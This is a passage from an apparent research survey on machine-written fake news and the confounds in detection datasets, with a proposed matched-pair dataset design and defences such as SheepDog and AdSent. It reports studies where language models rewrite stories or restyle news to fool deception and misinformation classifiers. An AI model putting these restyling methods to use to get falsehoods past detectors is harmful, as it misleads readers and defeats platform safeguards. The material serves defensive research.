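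### What happens when a model tries to sound deceptive

An experiment published in October 2026 supports the claim that a model's style doesn't follow its user's intentions. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used true and invented personal stories and a classifier that told them apart with 78% accuracy. They asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite a true story to sound invented, or an invented one to sound true, without changing its meaning. Each had up to ten attempts and received the classifier's result after every one.

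The table shows how often the rewriting changed the verdict, and how it changed two cues that psychologists associate with honesty and lying. The sensory score is higher when a text has more words about perception and fewer about thinking. In theory, a higher score suggests a real memory.

| | Invented story, made to sound true | True story, made to sound invented |
|---|---|---|
| People: verdict changed | 52.7% | 52.2% |
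| Llama 3.3: verdict changed | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| People: change in sensory score | +0.81 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.3: change in sensory score | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| People: change in words about thinking | −0.91 | +1.93 |
| Llama 3.3: change in words about thinking | −1.36 | −2.32 |

People reversed the direction of both cues when the goal changed, while Llama always moved them towards what the classifier associated with true stories. This made Llama very good at disguising invented stories as true ones and almost useless at the reverse.

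The instruction did make some difference to Llama's writing, although it changed the strength of the effect more than its direction. On its first attempt, Llama got 53.8% of the invented stories past the classifier when told to make them sound true, and 35.4% when told only to paraphrase them. The experiment used only one classifier. It also gave Llama existing stories to reword, so it doesn't show how a model writes when it has to invent false news.

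A falsehood could also leave a trace inside the model rather than in its prose. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites research on this possibility, including work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on how language models represent true and false statements internally. A platform usually receives only the finished text, so it can't observe the model that wrote it. It could run the text through another model and examine that model's internal state, but the result would depend on what the second model knew about the claim. This method would be of little use for a false report about a council vote held the night before.

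## Do the datasets measure truth or the way a text was produced?

Detectors trained on both true and false machine-written articles from GossipCop++ usually separate the two well. But ChatGPT made the true articles by paraphrasing complete ones and invented the false articles from a headline and a short description. A detector could therefore succeed by recognizing how an article was made.

### Paraphrased truth and invented falsehood

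Because of this difference in method, the label in GossipCop++ correlates with the prompt, the amount of source material, the length of the article, and probably the amount of specific detail. Su, Cardie and Nakov compare the word and sentence counts of the four classes in an appendix. Human-written false articles average 564 words and human-written true ones apparently about 625. Machine-written articles are shorter, especially the false ones. Even the paraphrases differ noticeably in length from human-written true articles, although they were supposed to stay about as long as their sources. Su, Cardie and Nakov acknowledge that length might make it easier to tell true machine-written articles from false ones. Even a detector that reads only the first few hundred words could use whether an article ends within that limit.

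A benchmark for authorship detectors shows how much the way a text is produced can affect detection. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, collected 1,800 human-written texts and had four language models produce three new versions of each. Each model wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote its own new text. The table shows the percentage of texts of each type that two detectors flagged as machine-written, at thresholds that flagged 1% of the human originals.

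| How the model produced the text | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it from a topic | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| Rewrote a human text | 30.8 | 15.1 |
| Rewrote its own text | 78.3 | 83.0 |

A model chose the final wording in all three cases, yet the detectors missed most of the human texts it had rewritten. Rewriting alone can't explain this, because the detectors still caught about four in five of the texts that a model had written and then rewritten. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) excludes datasets of rewritten human texts on the grounds that such texts are closer to human and machine co-writing than to independent generation.

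The true machine-written articles in GossipCop++ are rewritten human texts, while ChatGPT wrote most of the text in each false one. A program that measured only how machine-like an article reads could therefore tell many of the true ones from the false ones. This would explain why ALBERT-large, trained without any machine-written true articles, flagged nearly all the machine-written false articles but fewer than half of the machine-written true ones. Perrone and Romano used different detectors and generators, so their percentages can't be applied to GossipCop++, but their results are consistent with this explanation.

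Human readers show a similar difference. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of false machine-written texts and 44.6% of true ones. The false texts may have read more like machine writing, or participants may have suspected a machine when a story sounded untrue.

Testing a detector on PolitiFact++ can't show whether it has learned to recognize how articles were produced, because ChatGPT made the true and false articles in the same two ways as in GossipCop++. A better test would use true articles that a model expanded from a headline and false articles that a model paraphrased. A detector that had learned the production method would flag the true articles and pass the false ones. In the Urdu datasets of Ali and colleagues, where GPT-4o paraphrased both true and false items, machine-written text was no longer easier to judge than human-written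 text. These datasets also differ in language and subject, but on present evidence the production method probably accounts for much of the high accuracy on GossipCop++.

### MegaFake has the same problem on a larger scale

*MegaFake* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2024) expanded FakeNewsNet far more than GossipCop++ did. It used two language models, GLM and Llama, and six procedures to produce 129,085 articles labeled false and 41,706 labeled true. The table gives the average length, in words, of the articles based on GossipCop.

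| Procedure | What the model did | Label | GLM | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing enhancement | Polished a true article | True | 230 | 337 |
| News summarization | Combined two true articles | True | 263 | 440 |
| Content manipulation | Changed events, statements or numbers in a true article | False | 398 | 472 |
| Information blending | Combined a true article with a false one | False | 308 | 415 |
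| Narrative generation | Wrote a story from a message taken from a true or false article | False | 227 | 349 |
| Sheep's clothing | Rewrote a false article soberly or a true one sensationally | False | 291 | 359 |

Writing enhancement and content manipulation are the closest here to a matched pair. Both began with true articles, and Llama produced 11,945 of each, so the source articles were probably the same. But the model had to make the true version "more objective and professional", while it had to keep the original style and a similar length for the false version. The false versions were 73% longer on average with GLM and 40% longer with Llama. In GossipCop++ the machine-written false articles are shorter, so a detector that learned to use length on one dataset could misclassify articles in the other.

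Some of the labels don't describe truth. In the "sheep's clothing" procedure, the model is instructed to make a true article sensational or emotional without changing its content or meaning, and the result is labeled false. Llama produced 15,729 of these articles from GossipCop, the same as the number of narratives, which also came from both true and false sources. If the procedures used every available source once, 11,945 of the 15,729 (about three-quarters) are true stories retold in a more excitable tone. Wang, Ng and colleagues justify the category with a theory about how style signals credibility. A sensational account of true events can mislead, but a detector trained on these labels is learning to flag the tone.

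Narrative generation has a related weakness, because an article the model writes from a true message counts as false even if the model added nothing untrue. An automated check of several categories, including both true ones, found factual inconsistencies at a rate of 11.37%. People reviewed 1,708 articles, but they rated fluency, toxicity and general quality, which don't establish whether an article's claims are true.

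### Confounds inherited from human-written news

Datasets such as GossipCop++ and MegaFake also inherit problems from the human-written news they start with. The best documented is that an article's publisher can reveal its label. Zhou and colleagues showed that a detector can score in the mid-nineties by recognizing websites alone. A detector could easily do the same on ISOT, the collection Mehdiyev used for his rewriting test, because all 21,417 true articles come from Reuters and the 23,481 false ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

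*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited ISOT with simple programs that weight words and pairs of words. The most obvious formatting cue was the news agency's name, which appeared in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones. ISOT also contained 6,251 duplicates, so with an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set.

Removing the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicates only lowered the F1 score from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the highest weights still left it at 0.926, and training on just 543 articles gave 0.933. The agency's style evidently shows throughout its vocabulary, so cleaning the text can't remove it. Removing the Reuters datelines, as Mehdiyev did, would therefore have left most of the cue in place.

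Testing on new publishers is a better remedy, but incomplete. Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa did best on unfamiliar sites that resembled a training site with the same label. A new propaganda site that imitates a respectable newspaper would be much harder to classify.

Topic can reveal the label just as completely. In ISOT, the topic labels of true and false articles don't overlap, so a classifier that sees only the topic label gets a perfect score. Verma also trained on some topics and tested on others. F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, mostly because the proportions of true and false articles also changed. With matched proportions, it was 0.9427. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.9993 on familiar topics and only 0.689 on new ones with matched proportions, so this more powerful model depended more on topic than the first. Even this test was too easy, because all the true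 articles still came from Reuters.

When Verma tested the ISOT detectors on LIAR, the collection of short political claims, the detectors did little better than guessing. They gave a randomly chosen false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen true one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, which may account for some of the failure.

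Thibault and colleagues looked for topic cues in many datasets by training a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each. They flagged 12 datasets where those words predicted the label unrealistically well. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labeled "false", and only the labels on tweets about Trump vary much. A detector trained on these tweets could learn to distrust any mention of a politician.

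Dates are a problem mainly when they identify an event. Thibault and colleagues could predict labels in two rumor collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16, from the first three digits of each tweet's identification number, which reflect its posting time. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) traces this kind of cue to keyword searches that collected many near-identical posts about the same event, all with the same label. Random splits then put some of these posts in the training set and others in the test set. In one collection, the name "paul walker" predicted the label "true".

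Time by itself seems to do less harm. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on news from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019, and its accuracy did not clearly decline as the gap grew. Verma found almost no loss between periods within ISOT, although 2,926 of the dataset's false articles have dates outside the range of the true ones. Splitting a dataset by event is therefore more important than splitting it by date alone.

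Label noise adds errors that no train-test split can fix. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and closely resembled coverage on trusted sites, but it was labeled "unreliable" because of its publisher.

GossipCop has a different source of errors. Its fact-checks often didn't link to the original story, so Shu and colleagues had a program search for it. For a headline such as "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report", the program removed the "NOT" and searched for the rest. This search can return the wrong article. Zhou and colleagues found an article labeled false that only collected celebrities' tweets about a terrorist attack in New York. Any such mistakes carry over into datasets built on GossipCop.

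A single generator can also distort the results. In MegaFake, GLM and Llama generated articles from the same source collections with the same prompts. Yet DeBERTa's F1 on false articles was 0.82 in the GLM version of the dataset and 0.89 in the Llama version, even though both versions also included human-written articles. GossipCop++ uses only ChatGPT to generate text, so we can't tell from it how much the results depend on that model.

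### Building a crossed dataset

*ARB* is about authorship, but its design is a good model for a dataset about veracity. Perrone and Romano kept every version of a source text together as a matched set. They used the same prompts for all four models, drew equal numbers of short, medium and long originals, and analyzed only complete sets. A veracity dataset would also need a false counterpart for each true text, produced the same way.

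The invented report about the Harlow Bay pool can show how this would work:

1. **Check the source.** An editor confirms the report against the council's minutes and lists its facts. The council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close the pool for eight months for roof repairs. The editor also records the publisher, date and event.
2. **Change one fact.** In a second list, "eight months" becomes "three months". The editor confirms from the minutes that the new claim is false.
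3. **Write the human pair.** A reporter writes a 150-word article from the true list. The reporter then makes the false version by changing only the length of the closure.
4. **Generate the machine pairs.** One model writes a 150-word article from each list, using the same prompt. It also rewrites each of the reporter's articles, again with one prompt for both.
5. **Check every version.** Two people who don't know the intended labels compare each article with the minutes. If a rewrite says only that the pool will close "temporarily", the false claim has gone, and the pair must be regenerated or dropped.

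The result is six articles, which might contain these sentences:

| How the article was produced | Key sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | "The pool will be shut for eight months while the roof is fixed." | True |
| Reporter | "The pool will be shut for three months while the roof is fixed." | False |
| Model, from notes | "The facility will close for eight months to allow roof repairs." | True |
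| Model, from notes | "The facility will close for three months to allow roof repairs." | False |
| Model, rewriting the reporter | "Swimmers face an eight-month closure during work on the roof." | True |
| Model, rewriting the reporter | "Swimmers face a three-month closure during work on the roof." | False |

Authorship, production method, publisher, date and topic are now the same within each pair. Length should be similar too, but it needs to be measured. In *ARB*, the prompt asked for about the same length, but the human originals averaged 297 words and the rewritten versions 227.

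Real models won't produce pairs as tidy as those in the table, so the checks in step 5 are essential. *ARB* didn't filter its generated texts for meaning. Automated checks found that 0.67% of them were very short, refusals, duplicates or not in English, but those checks wouldn't catch a changed fact. Dropping incomplete sets also matters, because a model may refuse to write some false articles. Mehdiyev's missing Gemini rewrites were mostly about strongly partisan subjects. If only the false half of such pairs were missing, the true class would have more partisan stories than the false class.

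All six articles must go into the same set, either training or test. The test set should contain events, publishers, dates and at least one generator that don't appear in training. Splitting the data this way requires good records from the start. In FakeNewsNet, only 3,558 of the 5,323 false GossipCop articles and 9,119 of the 16,817 true ones have timestamps, so a split by date would exclude much of the collection.

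Before releasing a dataset, its makers should test whether simple models can predict the labels, such as one that uses only the word count and another that only weights individual words. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of test. On r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, a word-weighting model reached 86.9% accuracy and BERT reached 86.4%, which strongly suggests that models could predict the labels from vocabulary alone.

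Results should include accuracy for each of the four classes, with notes-based and rewritten machine text reported separately. They should also include how often a detector gives the false article in a pair a higher score than the true one. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/n) for n independent pairs. That is 2.5 percentage points for 400 pairs, but about 5 points for 97, the number of machine-written false articles in PolitiFact++, so a result of 55% on 97 pairs would be very little evidence that a detector does better than guessing.

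Nothing in the wording about the Harlow Bay pool shows whether the closure will last three months or eight. A text-only detector should score about 50% on pairs like this, and a much higher score would suggest that the dataset still contains a shortcut. Some pairs would be easier, for instance if the changed fact contradicted the rest of the article or something the detector learned in earlier training.

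One objection is that minimal pairs are harder to detect than most real falsehoods. Propagandists invent whole events, often implausible ones, and choose subjects that will make people angry. A detector could be useful against those stories and still fail on pairs that differ by one number. The dataset should therefore have a second part with larger inventions, where true and false articles come from equally detailed notes and the same prompts. It should also include naturally occurring human falsehoods, even though these can't be matched as closely. Reporting results for each part separately would show whether a detector can detect obvious inventions, small factual changes or both.

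### Polished and translated text

A crossed dataset should also cover mixed authorship, such as a reporter's draft that a model has polished. The *ARB* results suggest that putting such texts in the same "machine-written" class as texts a model wrote from a topic would hide important differences.

The same matched design works for these cases. Suppose a Harlow Bay resident writes a post about the pool in Polish and a model translates it into English. To make the false counterpart, the resident changes "eight months" to "three months" in the Polish version, and the model translates it with the same prompt. A bilingual reader then checks that the translation kept the duration. The claims in the two translations differ only in the duration, so a detector that flags both is reacting to the translated style or to the subject.

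The dataset should record who supplied the facts, who wrote the first draft and how much the model changed, rather than use a simple authorship label. According to Perrone and Romano, Dycke and colleagues argue that any label for a whole document depends on a threshold, the minimum share of machine-written words that makes it "machine-written". Many datasets don't specify this threshold.

Dycke and colleagues also recorded people writing with language models. They found that artificial datasets misrepresent this process, including how much of the text the model writes and how often the writing switches between person and model. A crossed dataset should therefore include some articles from recorded writing sessions, as well as articles that a model polished on request.

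### How existing datasets compare

Some datasets lack a class that a crossed design needs. *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models* (Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, 2025) combined public data with machine-written false news and tested eight classifiers. Its dataset has no accurate machine-written news, so it can't be used to measure how often a classifier would wrongly flag such news. The benchmark in *Many Ways to Be Fake* also lacks that class, although Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims from the fact-checking site Snopes.

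The newest dataset here, Weibo26, comes much closer to a crossed design. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, built it from 15,154 Chinese news items with images, dating from 2024 to 2026. They labeled each item separately for truth and for whether it contains machine-generated content. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL wrote the machine-generated text from images that accompanied real news. They wrote accurate reports for some images and introduced errors into other reports, such as a wrong place, time or outcome. All three reviewers had to agree before an item went into the dataset, and items about the same event stayed in the same part of the split.

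| Dataset | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | All four classes, with results for each | True text paraphrased, false text invented; one generator; different lengths |
| MegaFake | Very large; two generators | Different prompts for true and false text; many true stories labeled false; main results combine human and machine text |
| Three-class dataset (Sabri) | Separates human-written from machine-written false news | No machine-written true class |
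| Urdu datasets (Ali) | All four classes; same prompts for true and false text | One generator; false headlines much longer; discrepancies in 9% of a checked sample |
| Weibo26 | Truth and machine involvement labeled separately; unanimous human review; split by event | No matched true and false pairs; main results combine human and machine text |

Weibo26 improves on GossipCop++ because its true and false machine-written texts both start from images of real news. But each source item produced only one new item, so no report appears in both a true and a false version. The true human-written items also come from official and media reports, while the false ones come from debunked stories. Some of the supposedly human-written posts may have been written with a language model, because they date from 2024 or later and the review checked whether they were true but not who wrote them.

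The Urdu datasets come closest to a fair comparison of text alone. Their main weakness is that true and false headlines differ in length. This difference existed before the paraphrasing, so choosing headlines of similar length at the start would remove it.

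## Can retraining stop detectors relying on style?

Detectors pick up shortcuts from their training data, so most remedies change that data. One adds accurate machine-written articles, so that machine writing no longer predicts "false". Others train the detector on each article in several styles, or remove the style before classification. Each has raised accuracy on some test. It is harder to show that the gain holds when a different language model writes the text or a new prompt restyles it, and that the remedy doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary articles.

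### Adding accurate machine-written articles

The simplest remedy is to add accurate machine-written text to the training data. In the 2023 study of GossipCop++, detectors trained without any such text flagged much of it as false. Su, Zhuo and colleagues then added ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles, labelled "true", and retrained the same ten models. The table shows the accuracy of four of them before and after retraining, in percent.

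| Detector | GossipCop++, machine-written true | GossipCop++, human-written false | PolitiFact++, machine-written true | PolitiFact++, human-written false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 24.2 → 90.7 | 78.0 → 84.5 | 25.8 → 89.7 | 68.0 → 73.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 31.2 → 90.6 | 69.7 → 78.2 | 27.8 → 87.6 | 61.9 → 58.8 |
| ALBERT-large | 58.0 → 93.5 | 56.4 → 62.4 | 59.8 → 91.8 | 29.9 → 40.2 |
| DeBERTa-base | 41.5 → 94.9 | 57.4 → 70.6 | 39.2 → 92.8 | 43.3 → 75.3 |

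All ten models reached at least 87% on machine-written true articles in both datasets. They also caught more human-written falsehoods, except that RoBERTa-base lost 3 points on PolitiFact++, a difference of only three articles out of 97.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues report the retrained detectors' accuracy on these two classes only, not on human-written true articles. Accuracy on those could have fallen, because a detector can catch more human-written falsehoods simply by flagging more human-written text. The follow-up by Su, Cardie and Nakov suggests that it did. When they made half of the true training articles machine-written, RoBERTa-large caught more human-written falsehoods, but its accuracy on human-written true articles fell by 14 points. In that experiment the paraphrases replaced human-written articles instead of being added to them, so the 2023 remedy may have reduced this accuracy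 less.

ChatGPT wrote both the added articles and the test articles, using the same method. PolitiFact++ covers politics instead of celebrities but keeps the same generator and method. The results therefore don't show whether the retrained detectors would accept accurate text from another model.

In the enlarged training set, every ChatGPT paraphrase is true and every ChatGPT invention is false, so a detector could do well by learning to label paraphrases as true. Retraining would then help a propagandist who had ChatGPT paraphrase a false article. Paraphrasing the human-written false articles in the test set with the same prompt would be an easy way to check for this.

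### SheepDog

Wu and colleagues designed SheepDog to withstand restyling. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite every training article in four tones. Two of these, "objective and professional" and "neutral", imitate reliable sources, while "emotionally triggering" and "sensational" imitate unreliable ones. For each article, training uses the original, one rewrite in a reliable tone and one in an unreliable tone. RoBERTa processes all three, and training lowers the sum

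L = L_news + L_style + L_attr.

L_news is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the original article. L_style makes the predictions for the two rewrites agree with the prediction for the original. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the detector gives the original a probability p of being false and a rewrite a probability q, the divergence, with the original as the reference, is

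p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

This is zero when p and q are equal. If p is 0.9, it is about 0.23 when q is 0.6 and about 0.01 when q is 0.85. L_style is the average of this value over the two rewrites. It does not depend on which label is right, so a detector that gave every article the same score would make it zero. Only the other two terms train the detector to match the labels.

L_attr trains the detector to predict reasons for distrusting an article. For each false article, GPT-3.5 judged which of four reasons applied, without looking anything up: a lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and inconsistency with reputable sources. Wu and colleagues set all four to "no" for every true article. The targets therefore largely repeat the true-or-false label, with some detail from GPT-3.5 about the false articles.

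The next table gives macro-F1, in percent, on test articles that GPT-3.5 rewrote, with true ones in the style of the National Enquirer and false ones in the style of CNN.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Labeled Unreliable News |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog without the restyled versions | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
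| SheepDog without GPT-3.5's reasons | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| SheepDog trained with LLaMA2-13B in place of GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| SheepDog, only "neutral" and "sensational" rewrites | 79.7 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog, only "neutral" and "emotionally triggering" rewrites | 80.4 | 73.6 | 76.8 |

The 33-point gain on Labeled Unreliable News is far too large to be chance, but the gain on PolitiFact comes to about four articles out of 90. SheepDog also did no worse than RoBERTa on the unaltered articles, scoring 88.4, 75.8 and 93.0 on the three benchmarks against RoBERTa's 87.4, 74.1 and 82.1.

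Nearly all of the benefit comes from the restyled articles. Without them, SheepDog is hardly better than RoBERTa, whereas removing GPT-3.5's reasons lowers the score by less than a point. But removing the restyled articles also removes L_style, which has nothing to compare without them. The ablation therefore can't separate the effect of the extra articles from the effect of making the predictions agree.

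Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B, a much larger model, with and without the restyled articles, using no agreement term in either case. The restyled articles raised its score by about 8 points on each benchmark, though only to 44.4, 56.1 and 42.2. More varied training text therefore seems to help at least a little by itself. LLaMA2 went through its training data only once, so its low scores aren't evidence that the agreement term is essential.

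### Rewriting that SheepDog had not trained on

SheepDog's training prompts name a tone, while the prompts in its main test name a publisher. The version trained with LLaMA2's rewrites was also tested on articles restyled by a different language model, GPT-3.5. It lost almost nothing on two benchmarks and about 4 points on the third. This is the best evidence that the method can carry over from one language model to another.

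The tone of the training rewrites mattered more than the choice of model. On Labeled Unreliable News, SheepDog scored about 86 when its unreliable-sounding rewrites were "sensational" and about 77 when they were "emotionally triggering". "Sensational" describes the National Enquirer well, so the detector probably did better because its training happened to match the attack, which a defender can't count on.

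Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, use a language model to generate many restyling prompts, favor those that the current detector handles worst, and train the detector on the restyled text. They report better detection and more resistance to restyling. The search covers a broader range of styles than four fixed tones, but it finds only weaknesses that the chosen language model can reach through prompts.

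Tahmasebi and colleagues tested SheepDog against a different attack, which changed the emotional tone of the test articles. When they made true articles negative and false ones positive, SheepDog's macro-F1 fell from 89.9 to 78.4 on PolitiFact and from 77.1 to 70.6 on GossipCop. RoBERTa's fell further, from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. Training on varied tones evidently gave SheepDog some general protection.

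A neutral rewrite did less damage on PolitiFact, where SheepDog's macro-F1 fell to 83.0, but far more on GossipCop, where SheepDog flagged more than 90% of the true articles. On PolitiFact, too, the harm was on true articles, where accuracy dropped from 91.3% to 68.9%. Accuracy on false articles rose from 87.8% to 97.8%. SheepDog's own training included a "neutral" tone, so an unfamiliar tone probably doesn't explain the harm. The new prompt also forbade the model to change facts, summarize or expand, and its rewrites may have differed from GPT-3.5's neutral ones in ways nobody measured, such as length or layout. Whatever the cause, a detector trained to ignore four versions of a style can still react strongly to another version.

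### Rewriting every article before classification

Tahmasebi and colleagues propose a detector of their own, AdSent, which tries to remove differences in tone instead of learning to ignore them:

1. A language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone.
2. LLaMA-3.1-8B trains on the neutral versions, with the original true or false labels.
3. When a new article arrives, the language model rewrites it neutrally too, and the trained detector classifies the rewrite.

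On neutral test articles, AdSent reached a macro-F1 of about 88 on PolitiFact and 78 on GossipCop, compared with 83 and 40 for SheepDog. Those articles match AdSent's training data exactly in style, so the comparison favors AdSent. A fairer test used PolitiFact articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of news publishers, which AdSent had not trained on. AdSent scored between 84 and 88 on the four versions, and SheepDog scored between 80 and 82. Both scored 89.9 on the unaltered articles.

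AdSent's neutral training did not remove the effect of a tabloid style on accurate news. AdSent correctly classified 95.5% of the 45 true PolitiFact articles in their original wording but only 77.8% of them in the style of the National Enquirer, so false alarms rose from two to ten. SheepDog did slightly better on these tabloid versions, at 80.0%. AdSent's overall score was higher because it caught more of the false articles.

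AdSent also uses a far larger model than SheepDog's RoBERTa. The comparison includes LLaMA-3.1-8B without fine-tuning but not the same model fine-tuned on the original articles, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the neutral rewriting and how much from the larger model.

In principle, passing every article through one rewriter could also weaken authorship as a cue, because the detector would then read only machine-written text. Tahmasebi and colleagues did not test this. Perrone and Romano's results for authorship detectors make the benefit doubtful, since traces of who wrote the first draft apparently survived rewriting. Rewriting every article also takes time and computing power, and a rewriter could soften the claim that the detector is supposed to judge.

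*ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025) applies the idea of tone-resistant detection to conspiracy theories, which a language model can disguise by making them sound less negative. Like AdSent, it covers only one kind of disguise, and a writer can use many others.

### Separating content from style

A more ambitious approach is to remove style from the detector's internal representation of an article. Wei and colleagues describe two recent versions. Vu and colleagues separate an article's meaning from its writing style, sentiment and signs of credibility. Fei and colleagues use invariant learning, which trains a network to represent an article and its disguised version in the same way. SheepDog applies a similar constraint to the detector's predictions instead.

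A typical network for separating style from content turns an article into two vectors. One goes to the true-or-false classifier, and the other to a classifier that predicts the style. Training penalizes the network when a third classifier can predict the style from the first vector. This method can only remove styles that are labeled in the training data. If the tabloid articles in the data are also the ones about celebrities, the network has no basis for treating a celebrity's name as content rather than style. Pairs of articles that differ only in style would provide that basis. A language model can generate them by rewriting articles, but they help only to the extent that the rewriting leaves the content unchanged.

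Wei and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly cover attacks that researchers defined in advance. SheepDog's sensitivity to the choice of tone fits that conclusion.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FactGuard*, separate content from style using words instead of vectors. A language model extracts an article's topic and the events it reports, leaving out most of the original wording. A language model also comments on whether the article conflicts with common sense. The final classifier combines the extract and the comments with the original article. The researchers tested each input on GossipCop and on Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media news. These are the macro-F1 scores.

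| Input to the classifier | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Extracted content | 0.690 | 0.769 |
| Common-sense comments | 0.678 | 0.698 |
| Extracted content and comments | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| All three | 0.801 | 0.805 |

On Weibo21, replacing the article with its extracted content lowered performance by nearly 8 points. Some of that drop may come from removing style, and some from facts lost in extraction. On GossipCop, the same change did not lower performance. He and colleagues used a different language model for extraction on each dataset, so the difference in results may reflect the models as well as the news articles.

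The full system performs best, but its input still includes the original article, with all its style. A smaller version, for users who can't afford to run a language model on every article, is trained to imitate the full system and takes only the original text as input. The main experiments include no restyled articles, so the good scores are not evidence that either version would withstand restyling.

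### Using rhetoric as a cue

Some researchers have instead used style on purpose. In *Capturing the Style of Fake News* (2020), Piotr Przybyła found that general-purpose text classifiers overfit to the sources in their training data. So he collected 103,219 documents from 223 sources and built two classifiers meant to depend on style in general, not on the habits of particular sites.

*Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, October 2026) uses a broader notion of style. A program turned 116,256 comments on TikTok videos about climate change into vectors and sorted them into 21 clusters. GPT-5 then grouped the clusters into six "discourse profiles", with a leftover group for emojis and other noise. One profile contains conspiratorial comments, another contains comments that defend science, and another contains remarks about local weather,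 such as an unusually warm winter in Minnesota. The classifier receives each comment's profile along with its text.

Gao and colleagues kept all comments on a video in the same data split and trained each model three times. Adding the profile as input significantly improved three fairly simple classifiers. RoBERTa-large improved on average, but its results varied so much that the gain could be chance. The lack of a clear gain may be because the profile is derived from the comment's text, where a stronger model could already detect the rhetoric.

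Unlike SheepDog and AdSent, this classifier sorts comments into seven types of climate misinformation. It has no category for accurate comments, so the result can't show whether profiles reduce false alarms. The labels come from another classifier, trained on 6,091 climate statements, and two people checked them on a sample of 100 comments. A better score may therefore mean closer agreement with the classifier that produced the labels, including its mistakes.

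Profiles could easily become a new shortcut. If most comments in the conspiratorial profile are false, a detector that used profiles to judge truth would be more likely to misclassify an accurate comment that uses the same rhetoric. A language model could also rewrite a false comment to fit a more respectable profile. Gao and colleagues included machine-rewritten comments in their checks for this kind of reason.

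### What remains without style

In terms of Bayes' rule, a perfect remedy would set the style term to zero. The detector would then depend on the content term, which reflects the people, subjects and kinds of story that appeared with the label "false" in its training articles. That term can be useful because some hoaxes recur, but it doesn't measure whether a new claim is true.

The result on GossipCop's extracted content shows that removing style may prove little. A summary of celebrity news keeps the celebrities' names, which were strong cues in Zhou and colleagues' headline test. A detector could therefore score 0.769 on these summaries without any information about who had really married or divorced.

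Much of what SheepDog learns seems specific to the collection it was trained on, rather than something general about truth. When Tahmasebi and colleagues trained it on PolitiFact and tested it on Labeled Unreliable News, it scored 66.3, classifying 57% of the true articles and 77% of the false ones correctly. The version that Wu and colleagues trained on Labeled Unreliable News had scored 93.0 on that collection. PolitiFact supplied only 360 training articles, which accounts for some of the difference. AdSent did better than SheepDog in the same test, though it too lost accuracy when the articles were neutral in tone.

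SheepDog's agreement term trains the detector to give the same answer when a claim is rewritten in a different style. It doesn't train the detector to distinguish articles that differ only in what they claim, such as the eight-month and three-month versions of the Harlow Bay pool report.

Adding pairs of true and false texts with the same style and subject to the training data would discourage the detector from relying on either feature, because neither would predict the label. But it would not give the detector the facts needed to check new claims, such as one about what another council decided.

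## Do language models that check claims avoid the problem?

Systems built on large language models can draw on facts that a retrained classifier lacks, because the models remember many from their training and can read sources that a search returns. These systems take three main forms:

- A zero-shot judge sees only the article and labels it using the wording and whatever the model already knows.
- A claim checker extracts the factual claims from an article, retrieves sources for each one and compares the claim with the sources.
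- A fact-checking agent chooses its own searches, decides which pages to open and stops when it has enough evidence.

When a zero-shot judge has no information about a claim, it can use only the wording. Claim checkers and agents also use evidence, but style can still affect how they phrase a claim, which sources they find and how heavily they weigh those sources.

### Zero-shot judges on restyled news

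A zero-shot judge is not trained on a labeled collection, so it cannot have learned that collection's shortcuts. It may still associate a sensational tone with falsehood, and in tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-13B performed much worse when the text was restyled.

In November 2026, Singh and colleagues looked more closely at such judges, using LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. After each article, they asked the model to choose "real" or "fake" and used the probability of its answer as a measure of its confidence. The articles came from Wu and colleagues' three benchmarks, in the original wording and in the four versions that rewrite true articles in the style of tabloids and false ones in the style of reputable news.

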